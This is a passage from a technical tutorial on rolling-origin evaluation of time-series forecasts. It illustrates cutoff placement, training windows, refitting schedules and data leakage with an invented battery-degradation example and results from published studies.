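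A large number of cutoffs doesn't guarantee good coverage either. *CastFSR* (2026), which introduces a forecasting system built on language models, used 60 cutoffs for each of five electricity markets. The cutoffs were 48 hours apart and each forecast covered 24 hours, so the test scored every other day. For Belgium and France, the first scored day was September 4, 2016, so the last was December 31. The test therefore included no spring or summer days for those two markets. Hosseini and colleagues had 203 years of monthly sunspot counts but put all 24 cutoffs in the last two years, although sunspot counts rise and fall over about eleven years.

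When the step doesn't divide the available range evenly, the result also depends on which end the tester counts from. With a step of two, the battery data has room for three cutoffs. Counting forward from 300 cycles gives 300, 500 and 700, and the straight line's mean absolute error two steps ahead is 3.6 points. Counting backward from 800 gives 800, 600 and 400, and the error is 5.6 points. Both tests are correct, but the second uses cutoffs later in the battery's life.

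### The same cutoffs for every horizon

In the first section's persistence table, the averages for short horizons included late cutoffs that the averages for long horizons lacked, and those cutoffs were the hardest. The table therefore understated how much accuracy falls as the horizon grows. Its average error roughly tripled between one and three steps ahead, but over the five cutoffs that both horizons share, the error more than quadrupled.

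Stopping at the last usable cutoff from step 4 prevents this, because every horizon then has the same *K* cutoffs. If the series is too short to drop the later cutoffs, the report should give the number of errors in each average, and preferably a second set of averages over the cutoffs that all horizons share.

Competing methods need the same cutoffs for the same reason. In the electricity study, a program checked before scoring that every method had forecast the same combinations of house, cutoff and horizon. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) requires identical cutoffs and compares two methods only on targets that both forecast.

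### Covering the whole life of a battery

A battery's knee comes only once, so the cutoffs have to cover every stage of its life. The table takes the straight-line forecast's two-step-ahead errors from the previous section and groups them by stage.

| Stage | Cutoffs (cycles) | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 300, 400 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 500, 600 | 4.2 |
| Late | 700, 800 | 9.1 |

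The overall average of 4.6 points describes only the middle of the battery's life.

Equal spacing in cycles can leave few cutoffs in the late stage. The invented battery's fade speeds up halfway through the record, so half of its cutoffs fall after that point. In many real batteries, the change would come later in the record. If a cell's fade sped up at 900 cycles and its data ended at 1,000, the last usable cutoff for a forecast 200 cycles ahead would be at 800, before the change. Even with a cutoff at every cycle, none would fall on the steep part of the curve unless the tester shortened the forecast horizon.

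If the data leave room, the tester can space the cutoffs by wear instead of time, for example by placing them at the first capacity readings at or below 97%, 94%, 91% and 88%. On the invented battery, these readings come at 300, 600, 700 and 800 cycles, so three of the four cutoffs fall after the fade speeds up. The line's average error rises to 5.9 points, although the method and the battery are the same. Any average over a battery's life depends on how many cutoffs fall in each stage, so the errors for each stage are more informative than a single average.

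A rule based on capacity has the advantage that the battery's owner can follow it too, since the current capacity is known at the cutoff. A tester could also place cutoffs at 50%, 70% and 90% of the battery's life, but only after the battery has failed. The tester can legitimately sort results by these percentages as long as the forecasting method never receives them, but the owner of a working battery can't tell which of those results applies.

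In tests on several batteries, long-lived cells supply more cutoffs than short-lived ones. The four test cells mentioned in the first section lasted between 168 and 1,887 cycles. With a cutoff every 100 cycles, the shortest-lived cell would contribute at most one cutoff and the longest-lived up to 18. If the tester pooled all the errors, the result would mostly reflect the longest-lived cell. Averaging the errors within each cell first, and then across cells, gives each cell equal weight.

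### What common software does

Most forecasting packages can run this procedure, but they ask for different settings and fill in the rest themselves.

By default, the tsCV function that Hyndman documents starts at the first observation and forecasts one step ahead. Many methods can't forecast from one or two observations, so their first errors are missing. If the user averages only the remaining errors, two methods may be scored on different sets of cutoffs.

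In the R package greybox, the user sets the number of cutoffs and the package calculates the first one by counting backward from the end of the data. Greykite also counts backward from the end. Svetunkov gives an example with 25 observations, eight cutoffs and forecasts up to three steps ahead. If every forecast must have its full length, the cutoffs run from observation 15 to 22. If later forecasts may be shorter, the cutoffs run from 17 to 24. Svetunkov warns that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

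In tidymodels, the older function rolling_origin defaults to a first training window of only five observations and a test period of one, according to its manual page. Its "skip" setting is easy to get wrong because the related package timetk counts it differently. In rolling_origin, a skip of 0 moves the cutoff by one observation, as shown in Debian's *Rolling Origin Forecast Resampling*, a copy of the function's source code. In timetk, a skip of 1 does this, according to Quantargo's *time series cv*. A skip of 7 on daily data therefore moves the cutoff by seven days in timetk and eight days in rolling_origin.

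Python users often use scikit-learn's TimeSeriesSplit. According to *sklearn.model_selection.TimeSeriesSplit*, it makes five splits by default and trains on the first *k* blocks of data to predict the next block. The number of splits therefore determines the length of each test period. With 1,200 days of data, each test period is 200 days long by default, even if the user only needs forecasts for next week. A Python tool from Business Science instead works backward from the end of the data, moving the cutoff by one forecast horizon each time so that test periods don't overlap.

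The table shows some of these settings applied to the invented battery. In every row, the straight line is fitted to all the readings up to the cutoff.

| Tool and settings | Cutoffs (cycles) | Mean absolute error, 2 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| tsCV, default start | 0 to 800 | 3.4 |
| greybox, six cutoffs, full-length forecasts | 300 to 800 | 4.6 |
| greybox, six cutoffs, shorter forecasts allowed | 400 to 900 | 5.5 |
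| rolling_origin, default first window | 400 to 800 | 5.5 |
| Business Science, first window of four, default step | 400, 600, 800 | 5.6 |
| TimeSeriesSplit, all defaults | 500 to 900 | none, as it forecasts only 1 step ahead |

The tsCV average is the lowest because it includes the cutoffs at 100 and 200 cycles, where the line is exactly right. (At 0 cycles there is only one reading and no line to fit.)

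In *NeuralProphet*, a paper on a forecasting package built on neural networks, Triebe, Hewamalage and colleagues (2021) use a nested scheme to save computation. They fit the model five times, on the first 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% of the data, and test each fit on the next 10%. Within each test period they move the cutoff one observation at a time, giving the model the new data without refitting it. A series of 1,000 observations then yields about 500 one-step forecasts from five fits. Neighboring test periods overlap by half, so observations between 75% and 95% of the way through the series are tested twice, and those in the 5% on either side are tested once. The first 70% is never tested, which would leave out the whole early stage of a single battery followed until it fails.

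### What to report

Readers can't reconstruct the cutoffs from the phrase "rolling-origin evaluation" alone. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) defines such a test by its test set size, horizon, step and type of training window. A reader who has these settings and the dates of the data can work out most of the rest, but two gaps are common.

Sources use "origin" in different ways. Hyndman's software labels each error with the last period of the training data, which is the cutoff as defined here. *CastFSR*, *Greykite* and *NeuralProphet* use "origin" for the first date of the forecast. An "origin of 600 cycles" could therefore mean that the reading at 600 was in the training data or that it had to be predicted. Stating the last training date avoids the confusion.

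*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* asks researchers to report excluded cutoffs, missing targets and the effective sample size. *CastFSR* is a good example of how to report the dates themselves. It gives the first origin for each dataset and the spacing and number of forecasts for each electricity market, and it states that 59 days in between were not scored. The report should also include the refitting dates, since moving them by 15 days changed some of the rankings in the study by Monahan and da Silva.

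For the invented battery, it would be enough to write: "The series has 11 capacity readings, taken every 100 cycles from 0 to 1,000. We placed six cutoffs, one every 100 cycles from 300 to 800, and included the reading at each cutoff in the training data. At each cutoff we refitted the line to all readings so far and forecast one and two steps ahead. Both averages use all six cutoffs, and no readings were missing."

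## What to train on at each cutoff

At each cutoff, the tester must also decide whether to refit the model or keep the parameters from an earlier cutoff and, if refitting, which earlier observations to use. In the previous sections, the tester refitted the straight line at every cutoff to all the readings so far. That is a poor choice late in the invented battery's life.

### The two kinds of window

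Number the observations from 1 and let *t* be the last one before the forecast. An expanding window contains observations

$$1, 2, \ldots, t$$

and a fixed-length window of length *w* contains

$$t-w+1, \ldots, t$$

When the cutoff moves forward by one observation, an expanding window and a fixed-length window both add the newest observation, but only the fixed-length window drops its oldest. At a cutoff of 600 cycles, the battery has seven readings, taken from 0 to 600 cycles. An expanding window uses all seven, while a fixed-length window of three uses only those taken at 400, 500 and 600 cycles.

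A long fixed-length window rules out the earliest cutoffs, and a fair comparison has to leave those cutoffs out for the expanding window too.

### A line through the last three readings

The table repeats the forecasts 200 cycles ahead with a line fitted to only the last three readings.

| Cutoff (cycles) | Readings used (%) | Fitted loss per 100 cycles | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) | Error (points) |
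|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99, 98, 97 | 1.0 | 95.0 | 95 | 0 |
| 400 | 98, 97, 96 | 1.0 | 94.0 | 93 | −1.0 |
| 500 | 97, 96, 95 | 1.0 | 93.0 | 90 | −3.0 |
| 600 | 96, 95, 93 | 1.5 | 90.2 | 86 | −4.2 |
| 700 | 95, 93, 90 | 2.5 | 85.2 | 81 | −4.2 |
| 800 | 93, 90, 86 | 3.5 | 79.2 | 75 | −4.2 |

The three-reading line has a mean absolute error of 2.75 points, compared with 4.6 for the line through all the readings. The two lines are identical up to 500 cycles because the readings up to then lie on a straight line. After that, the error of the three-reading line stays at 4.2 points, while the error of the line through all the readings rises to 10.4.

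The three-reading line's error levels off because its slope always lags the actual rate of loss by the same amount. The slope is the average of the last two losses. At 800 cycles those were 3 and 4 points, so the line falls by 3.5 points per 100 cycles. The next two losses are 5 and 6 points, an average of 5.5, so the line is too shallow by 2 points per 100 cycles, or 4 points over 200 cycles. The remaining 0.2 points arise because the line passes slightly above the last reading. At 700 cycles every loss is one point smaller, so the error is the same.

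The full-history line lags further behind the battery's actual decline at each cutoff. At 800 cycles, the fit still includes the five early intervals in which the battery lost only one point each, so the line falls too slowly, at just 1.6 points per 100 cycles. It also passes 2.6 points above the last reading, so the forecast starts too high.

At 800 cycles, the three-reading line forecasts that the battery will be below the failure threshold at 1,000 cycles, and the full-history line does not. But the three-reading line's error levels off only because this battery's losses grow by the same amount each time. If they grew by ever larger amounts, its forecasts would also get steadily worse.

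### When the readings are noisy

A line fitted to three readings depends heavily on each of them. If the last reading is 1 point too low, the forecast two steps ahead drops by 1.8 points, compared with only 0.5 points for a line fitted to nine readings.

Suppose again that every reading has a random measurement error with a standard deviation of 1 point. For a battery that kept losing one point per 100 cycles and never reached a knee, the three-reading line would have a typical error of 2.2 points at every cutoff. The full-history line would be more accurate at every cutoff, with a typical error that falls from 1.6 points with four readings to 0.8 with nine, as in the previous section.

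Each forecast of the invented battery's capacity combines this noise with the errors in the table above. The next table gives the resulting root mean square error, measured against the true capacity.

| Cutoff (cycles) | Last three readings | All readings |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 600 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 700 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| 800 | 4.7 | 10.4 |

The full-history line is now more accurate at the first three cutoffs, and the three-reading line is more accurate at the last three. A tester who used only the early cutoffs would choose the full-history line, which is less accurate later in the battery's life. Over all six cutoffs, the three-reading line is still more accurate unless the measurement error exceeds about 2.7 points.

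### When old data are worth keeping

In general, more data reduce the random error in a model's parameters, while data from a time when the series behaved differently add a systematic error, or bias. The simplest case is a series that varies around a constant average until the average shifts by an amount δ. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose there are *v*₁ observations from before the shift and *v*₂ from after it. If the forecaster estimates the average from all of them, the expected squared error of the estimate is

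$$\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{v_1+v_2}$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the effect of noise. With only the newer observations, there is no bias and the error is σ²/*v*₂. A little algebra shows that using everything is better when

$$\delta^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{v_1}+\frac{1}{v_2}\right)$$

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 250 observations on each side of the shift. The average of all 500 is off by half the shift, which adds δ²/4 to the squared error. By the formula above, the old data help only if the shift is smaller than 0.09σ. With only ten observations after the shift, the old data would help if the shift were smaller than 0.32σ. The paper's method compares the long window with the short one on recent data and rejects the long one if it does worse by more than a threshold.

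Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, worked out the same trade for regression models whose coefficients change suddenly. The standard advice was to use only data from after the break, but they showed that including some older data often gives better forecasts. They wrote the expected squared forecast error as

$$\sigma_2^2\,(1 + B_m + E_m)$$

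where *m* is the first observation in the window and σ₂² is the variance of the noise after the break. *B* is the squared bias, which can only grow as the window reaches further back. *E* is the error from estimating the coefficients, which falls as the window gets longer, provided the older data are no noisier than the new. Older data are therefore most useful when the break is small, when the series became noisier at the break, or when little time has passed since.

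These results hold only if the predictors are unrelated to past and future noise, which Pesaran and Timmermann admit is often unrealistic. They therefore ran simulations with 5,000 artificial series per setup, each with 100 to 200 observations. When there was no break, the expanding window was the most accurate, though the alternatives were at most 2% or 3% worse. When the link between successive values weakened partway through, the expanding window was the worst method they tried. When only the amount of noise changed, it was generally the best again.

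In series of 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, the detection method placed the break at the 62nd on average. Methods that relied on this date therefore trained on nearly 40 observations instead of 25. They still forecast well, partly because 25 observations are so few that adding some older data helped. For small breaks, averaging the forecasts from many window lengths worked better than estimating a break date.

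A battery with a knee doesn't fit the single-break case, because its rate of fade keeps changing afterwards. Pesaran and Timmermann note that when a series has several breaks, early data become less and less useful if the coefficients keep moving the same way, but may be more useful than recent data if the coefficients swing back. Accelerating wear moves the coefficients the same way, so the argument for a short window is stronger for an ageing battery than for a business cycle.

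### Evidence from bond yields

Singh and colleagues compared fixed-length and expanding windows on 47 years of Treasury yields. The fixed-length window held 1,044 business days, about four years, and the expanding window started at that length.

ARIMA did about equally well with either window. Three methods built on decision trees did better with the expanding window. One of them, LightGBM, had an average error of 5.3% on the one-year yield with the expanding window and 7.0% with the fixed one. This may be partly because a longer history covers a wider range of yields, so fewer future values lie outside it. Results for the deep learning methods were mixed.

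Singh and colleagues also retuned each model's settings about every five years, using the training window at that point. The expanding window therefore gave the models more data for both tuning and fitting, and the comparison can't separate the two benefits.

### What can go wrong with each window

With an expanding window, the training set grows as the battery ages, so either could explain a change in the errors from one cutoff to the next. Errors might fall because the model has more data to learn from or because the battery has entered a stage that is easier to predict. They might rise because the battery has entered a harder stage or because outdated readings have built up in the training set.

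The tester can separate the effect of ageing from the effect of adding data by also running the test with a fixed amount of data. The expanding window has four readings at its first cutoff, so a fixed-length window of four is a natural comparison. On the invented battery, the error of the line fitted to four readings rises from 0 at 300 cycles to 5.5 points at 800. The amount of data never changes, so this rise must come from the battery's ageing. At 800 cycles, the line fitted to the full history misses by 10.4 points, and the additional 4.9 come from the five older readings.

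A fixed-length window avoids this confusion, but the tester's choice of length affects the result. If the tester tries many lengths and reports the best, the result will overstate how well the method forecasts, so any significance test has to account for all the lengths tried.

Another option is to choose the training length at each cutoff using only data available at that cutoff. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest holding back the most recent observations, forecasting them from training windows with different starting points, and picking the start with the smallest error. They also recommend a minimum length of two or three times the number of parameters. A straight line has two parameters, so it should have at least four to six readings, and the three-reading line has too few.

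This way of choosing the length responds to a change only after a delay. Suppose the battery's owner chooses between three readings and the full history by comparing their past errors 200 cycles ahead. At 700 cycles, the owner can score the forecasts made at 300, 400 and 500 cycles, but the two lines were identical at those cutoffs. The first forecasts that differ were made at 600 cycles, and the owner can't score them until 800. By then the battery has been fading faster for 300 cycles.

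*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) used simulations to test choosing the training window's length from the data. Its models summarize many economic series in a few common factors. When relationships were stable, the squared forecast errors were close to those from training on the full sample. When relationships changed suddenly or gradually, the ratio of the selected window's squared errors to the full sample's fell by at least 0.28.

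A fixed-length window also drops rare events. The 47 years of yield data included six recessions, so many of the four-year windows contained none, and a model trained on one of those windows had no example of how yields behave in a recession. A window shorter than a year can't cover all the seasons. If a battery's capacity recovered briefly after a long rest early in its life, a short window would soon drop that episode, and the model would have no example of a recovery to learn from when the battery next rested.

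### Giving old data less weight

Some schemes combine expanding and fixed-length windows. With a short series, the tester can start with an expanding window to keep the early cutoffs, then switch to a fixed length once there is enough data.

The tester can also keep all the data but give older observations less weight. With exponential weights, an observation that is *j* steps old gets the weight λ^*j*, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, the battery's latest reading has a weight of 1, the one before it has 0.5, and the one before that has 0.25. The tester then fits the line by minimizing the weighted sum of squared errors.

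The table compares this line with the others on the invented battery. The second column is the mean absolute error over the six cutoffs when the readings are exact. The third column is the typical error that noise alone would add at the 800-cycle cutoff if each reading had a measurement error of 1 point.

| Readings used | Error without noise | Error from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Last two | 2.2 | 3.6 |
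| Last three | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| Last four | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| All, with weights halved every 100 cycles | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| All, equally weighted | 4.6 | 0.8 |

Each row is less sensitive to noise than the one above it but slower to follow the battery's decline. The best choice would be two readings if the measurements were perfect and all of them if they were very noisy. Exponential weights involve the same tradeoff, since λ must be tuned just as the window length must.

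*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) calls the choice of window or weights a difficult problem for which no fully satisfactory procedure seems to exist. It distinguishes rare, large changes from frequent, small ones, and reports that the best weights for frequent, small changes are close to exponential. Such weights suit gradual change better than a sharp cutoff between old and new data. For sudden changes, *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) gives all observations between two breaks the same weight, but lets the weight differ between periods. In its simulations, this reduced the squared forecast error more than choosing a single window did.

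Averaging forecasts from several windows is simpler still. It works best when some forecasts are too high and others too low, so that their errors partly cancel. On the invented battery, every line is too high after the knee, so the average of the three-reading and full-history forecasts misses by 3.7 points, midway between their individual errors.

### Refitting, updating or leaving the model alone

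The training window matters only when the tester fits the model. Between fits, the tester can still give the model new data. Tashman listed as a separate choice whether to refit the model ("recalibration") or only update it, which keeps its parameters the same but starts its forecasts from the latest observations.

A simple model of the battery shows the difference. It starts from the latest reading and subtracts a constant loss for every 100 cycles. The owner sets this loss to the drop between the last two readings, which is 1 point at 300 cycles. After that, the owner can keep the original forecast, update only the starting point, or update the starting point and refit the loss. The table gives the absolute errors for each target from 500 to 1,000 cycles. The updated and refitted models always forecast 200 cycles ahead.

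| Target (cycles) | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone since 300 cycles | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 5.8 |
| Updated | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Refitted | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |

At 800 cycles, the updated model starts from the battery's correct capacity of 86% but still predicts a loss of 1 percentage point per 100 cycles, because updating doesn't correct the rate of fade. Refitting corrects the rate to 4 points per 100 cycles.

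With neural networks, one can also continue training the existing network on new data instead of starting again. *Incremental Multistep Forecasting of Battery Degradation Using Pseudo Targets* does this as each battery's readings arrive. When a network forecasts many steps ahead, the actual values for its latest forecasts are not yet known, so the method trains on stand-ins called pseudo targets.

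A test should refit the model and give it new data on the same schedule the forecaster will use in practice. If a company plans to refit its model every January and feed it new data every week, the test should do so too. A test that refits every week would measure the accuracy of a procedure the company won't use. The schedule can also change which model scores best, as it did at about a third of the air-quality stations that Monahan and da Silva studied. To choose a schedule, the tester can run several on the same cutoffs and compare the results.

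Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, compared update schedules for standard statistical models on large sets of monthly and daily series. The schedules ranged from choosing the model's form and estimating its parameters again whenever new data came in to changing nothing. According to *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026), the schedules in between kept the model's form and re-estimated its smoothing parameters, its starting values or both. Some of these were at least as accurate as redoing everything and took much less computation.

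### How often a retailer needs to retrain

In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) asked the same question about global models. A global model is a single model trained on many series at once, such as the sales of every product in a chain of shops.

Zanotti used two sets of sales data from forecasting competitions. M5 has daily sales at Walmart from 2011 to 2016, and the study used 28,298 of its series. VN1 has weekly sales of 15,053 products by online sellers from 2020 to 2024. The study tested ten models, five neural networks and five simpler machine-learning methods such as linear regression and XGBoost. Two were too slow to run on the larger M5 data.

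The test used an expanding training window and one year of cutoffs, a day apart for M5 and a week apart for VN1. The forecasts reached 28 days ahead for M5 and 13 weeks ahead for VN1. Zanotti refitted the models at ten intervals, from 7 to 364 days for M5 and from 1 to 52 weeks for VN1. At the longest intervals, the models were never refitted during the test year.

Refitting less often did little harm to accuracy. On M5, most models' errors hardly changed with the refitting interval, and the differences between intervals were not statistically significant. On VN1, refitting less often than every week made the forecasts slightly better. Even without refitting, most models' errors rose by less than 5%. CatBoost, a tree-based method, was less stable than the others.

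Prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain future sales with a given probability, were more sensitive to how often the models were refitted. Shops use these intervals to decide how much spare stock to hold. On M5, they got steadily worse as Zanotti refitted less often, by up to 5 or 6 percentage points, although the loss was not significant as long as he refitted at least every month or two. On VN1, they improved as the time between refits grew to about four weeks, then began to get worse.

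Doubling the shortest refitting interval nearly halved the computing time, refitting monthly often cut it by 75%, and never refitting cut it by about 90%. On M5, however, neural networks saved only about 50% at most. Assuming that computing costs $3.50 an hour, Zanotti estimated that a retailer of Walmart's size with daily data would spend about $750,000 with weekly refitting and nearly $250,000 with none. *The cost of ensembling*, a companion study of combined forecasts, also found that less frequent refitting lowered costs with little effect on accuracy.

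Zanotti attributes the result to stable demand in both datasets, which kept old parameters valid. This explains the lack of harm but not the improvement on VN1. It also makes the result less applicable to batteries, because wear keeps changing the series. A model fitted only to the early life of one battery will go out of date, as the updated model above did. A global model trained on many batteries that had already failed might not need refitting so often, because its training data would include knees. The retail study didn't test this, since it covered only sales.

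A forecaster can refit only when the errors exceed some limit, instead of fixing the interval in advance. Zanotti suggests this as a next step, and *Incremental Multistep Forecasting of Battery Degradation Using Pseudo Targets* describes an earlier system that works this way. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* proposes a trigger that also accounts for the downsides of changing the model. Testing such a rule requires running it at every cutoff, using only the errors that the forecaster would have known by then.

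### Recalibrating a sodium-ion model

*Long-horizon Forecasting of Sodium-ion Battery Charge-profile Evolution and Degradation* tested how often to recalibrate a model on a battery. The researchers used two sodium-ion cells of the same type, each cycled about 2,200 times under the same laboratory conditions. They trained a neural network on the first cell to predict voltage and current, from which they calculated capacity, and then used the network to forecast the second cell.

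Without any training on the second cell, the capacity forecasts were off by an average of 12.85 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to differences between the cells in initial capacity, rate of fade and the start of the knee. They then recalibrated the network at regular intervals, each time training it further on the latest data from the second cell and forecasting up to the next recalibration.

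| Recalibration interval | Longest forecast | Average capacity error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cycles | 200 cycles | 3.8 |
| 400 cycles | 400 cycles | 4.2 |
| 600 cycles | 600 cycles | 5.2 |
| Never | – | 12.85 |

The researchers conclude that correcting the model more often improves its forecasts. But the first two columns of the table change together. A network recalibrated every 200 cycles forecasts at most 200 cycles ahead, while one recalibrated every 600 cycles forecasts up to 600 cycles ahead. Shorter forecasts are usually easier, even if the model's parameters never change.

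The simple model of the invented battery can separate the effect of refitting from the effect of restarting at a more recent reading. Suppose it starts at 300 cycles with a loss rate of 1 point per 100 cycles and has to forecast the six readings from 400 to 900. A single forecast of all six has a mean absolute error of 3.3 points. Restarting from the latest reading every 200 cycles, with the loss rate unchanged, lowers the error to 2.3. Refitting the loss rate at each restart lowers it to 1.3. Refitting therefore accounts for half of the improvement, and the other half comes from making shorter forecasts from more recent readings.

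The split for the sodium-ion cell is unknown, but another result in the study suggests that forecast length matters. On the first cell, without recalibration, the same network's average capacity error was 1.1 points for forecasts of about 5 cycles and 2.4 points for forecasts of about 100. That increase of 1.4 points is as large as the difference between recalibrating every 200 and every 600 cycles. This increase and that difference come from different cells and different forecast lengths, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but forecast length alone might explain the differences between the three intervals.

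The causes of the much larger drop from 12.85 points are also hard to separate. Some of the drop probably comes from the additional training, since the network had not previously been trained on the second cell. But each recalibrated forecast also started from fresh measurements, which would have corrected part of the difference in capacity between the cells without any training. The evidence is also limited, because 2,200 cycles allow only eleven forecasts of 200 cycles and three full forecasts of 600, all on one cell.

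A cleaner experiment would restart every forecast from new measurements every 200 cycles and vary only how often the network is trained further. One version of the network would continue training at every restart, one at every second restart, one at every third and one never. All the forecasts would then be equally long and start from equally recent data, so any difference in error would come from the difference in training.

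## Keeping later information out of each test

A live forecast can't use later data because the data don't exist yet. In a test, the whole record is usually in one file, and a single line of code that reads past the training cutoff can cause leakage. The measured errors are then smaller than they will be in practice.

One check exposes many kinds of leakage. The tester runs the whole procedure for one cutoff, from raw data to forecast, then replaces every value after the cutoff with nonsense and runs it again. If the random seed is the same, the two forecasts should be identical. In the invented battery example, the tester could set the readings from 700 to 1,000 cycles to 50% and repeat the forecast from 600 cycles. If the forecast changes, a later reading has reached the model. The check must start from the raw data, because a file that has been cleaned or scaled may already contain the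 leak.

### Scaling, smoothing and summary features

Neural networks usually train better when their inputs lie in a small fixed range. Min-max scaling turns the lowest value in a series into 0 and the highest into 1. If the tester scales the battery's whole record at once, the reading of 93% at 600 cycles becomes

$$\frac{93-75}{100-75} = 0.72$$

Nobody could know at that cutoff that capacity would later fall to 75%, but the scaled series reflects that fall by placing the latest reading well above 0. The same reading would be 0 if the series were scaled using only the data up to 600 cycles. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against normalizing, smoothing or decomposing a whole series before splitting it.

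The usual remedy is to calculate the scale from the training data at each cutoff. *Incremental Multistep Forecasting of Battery Degradation Using Pseudo Targets* points out that this has a drawback for batteries, since it assumes that later data will have about the same average and spread as the training data. If the readings up to 600 cycles set the scale, the battery's last reading would be −2.6. Dividing by the battery's capacity when new uses only a number known from the start, but the model must still forecast values below any it has trained on.

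Smoothing can also leak later information into a test. A centered three-reading average replaces the reading at 600 cycles with the average of those at 500, 600 and 700. If the tester smooths the whole record this way and then fits the three-reading line at 600 cycles, the forecast for 700 misses by 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 from the raw readings. The smoothed forecast is better only because a third of its last input came from the reading being forecast. Averaging only the current and earlier readings avoids this. Interpolating across a gap from the readings on either side causes the same leak.

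Software packages such as tsfeatures and catch22 summarize a series as numbers that a model can use as inputs. Hewamalage and colleagues note that these features also leak later information if the tester computes them over the full record. The tester has to recompute them from the training data each time the cutoff moves, which can take a lot of computation. An extreme example is a battery's age as a share of its total life. At 600 cycles the invented battery has used 65.4% of its life, so a model with this input could divide 600 by 0.654 to find when the battery will fail.

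### Revised figures and late inputs

Overwriting the data after a cutoff doesn't reveal whether the values before it include later corrections. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of a country's output and may revise it for years. A test with a 2015 cutoff that uses today's file gives the model figures that nobody had in 2015.

Suppose the battery technician's meter first showed 94% at 600 cycles, and a recalibration some weeks later corrected this to 93%. A forecaster working before the correction would have fitted the three-reading line to 96, 95 and 94 and forecast 93% for 700 cycles, which is 3 points too high. A test that uses the corrected reading gives an error of only 1.7 points.

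To keep later information out of a test, the tester needs two dates for every value: the date it describes and the date it became available. The training data at each cutoff should include only values, and versions of values, that were available by then. If the first-published figures are still available, running the test on both those and the revised figures shows how much the revisions improved the forecasts. The tester also has to choose whether to score forecasts against the first or the latest version of the target, and report the choice.

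Some inputs arrive too late to be useful. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a model that forecasts one day ahead from summary statistics for the whole current day. It can't run until midnight, so if its users work from nine to five, they first see the forecast on the day it was meant to predict.

Other inputs are unknown until the target date. A battery model might predict fade from the temperature over the next 200 cycles. The test file contains the actual temperatures, but the battery's owner has only a forecast of them. A fixed charging schedule, by contrast, is known in advance. Overwriting the future data exposes the temperature leak only if the tester overwrites the inputs as well as the capacity readings. Listing when each input becomes available also helps.

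### Related series that run past the cutoff

When a global model trains on many series, one series may contain information about another's future. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid during 2024. They forecast metro ridership with a model trained only on other transport series, such as bus and train ridership. The mean absolute error was 439 when all the training data stopped before the metro test period. It fell 43%, to 248, when the other series continued through the test period, although the model had still seen no metro data. These series move closely together, so the effect would probably be smaller in a more varied collection.

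This kind of leakage is easy to miss when series cover different dates, because one series' training data can fall in the same months as another's test data. Hewamalage and colleagues give the M3 and M4 competitions as examples.

For batteries, the tester has to compare calendar dates as well as cycle counts. If another battery failed years before the test cutoff, all its readings can be used for training. But if it ran in the same room at the same time as the test battery, its readings after 600 cycles come from the period the tester is trying to forecast, and a hot summer would affect both batteries. The tester can check for this by finding the latest calendar date in the training data and comparing it with the cutoff date.

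### Targets that haven't happened yet

A model that forecasts *H* steps ahead learns from examples, each of which pairs the data up to some past cutoff *c* with the *H* values that followed. At a test cutoff *t*, an example is complete only if

$$c + H \le t$$

For forecasts two steps ahead from 600 cycles, the latest complete training example has its cutoff at 400. The example with its cutoff at 500 includes the reading at 700, which the technician hasn't taken yet. A program that builds all the examples and then splits them by the date of their inputs will include it by mistake. The tester can check for this by confirming that no training example has a target dated after the test cutoff.

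The same mistake can occur when a model learns continuously. *Incremental Multistep Forecasting of Battery Degradation Using Pseudo Targets* reports it in the implementation of FSNet, a neural network for forecasting streams of data. After each new observation, FSNet was updated using the errors of its whole forecast, including errors for values that had not yet been observed. A corrected version learns from each forecast only after all its target values have been observed, which means a delay of 30 cycles when forecasting 30 cycles ahead.

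The paper's pseudo targets avoid the wait. The first is a real reading, and the rest come from a straight line fitted to the last ten readings, which the method flattens if the line slopes upward. This uses no later information, but once a battery's fade accelerates, the line will run above the true capacity, so most of the targets will train the network to predict too little wear.

### Tuning and reporting on separate cutoffs

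A tester can leak information without giving any later data to the model. If the tester tries ten methods on the same cutoffs and reports the error of the best one, that error will tend to be too low, because that method won partly by luck. Suppose all ten are equally good, and chance gives their measured errors a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the ten will be about 0.8 points below the true error on average. Overwriting the later data can't reveal this leak, because it comes from the tester's choice of method.

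The remedy is to tune on earlier cutoffs and report on later ones. We can illustrate this with the rule of thumb from the second section, which predicts the same loss over the next 200 cycles whatever the battery's age. The actual losses from the six cutoffs between 300 and 800 cycles were 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 points. The constant with the smallest mean absolute error is the median of the losses used for tuning. If there is an even number of them, any value between the middle two works equally well, and the table uses the midpoint. The table shows how the rule performs at the last three cutoffs when tuned in different ways.

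| Cutoffs used for tuning (cycles) | Predicted loss (points) | Mean absolute error at 600, 700 and 800 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 600, 700, 800 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 300 to 800 | 6 | 3.0 |
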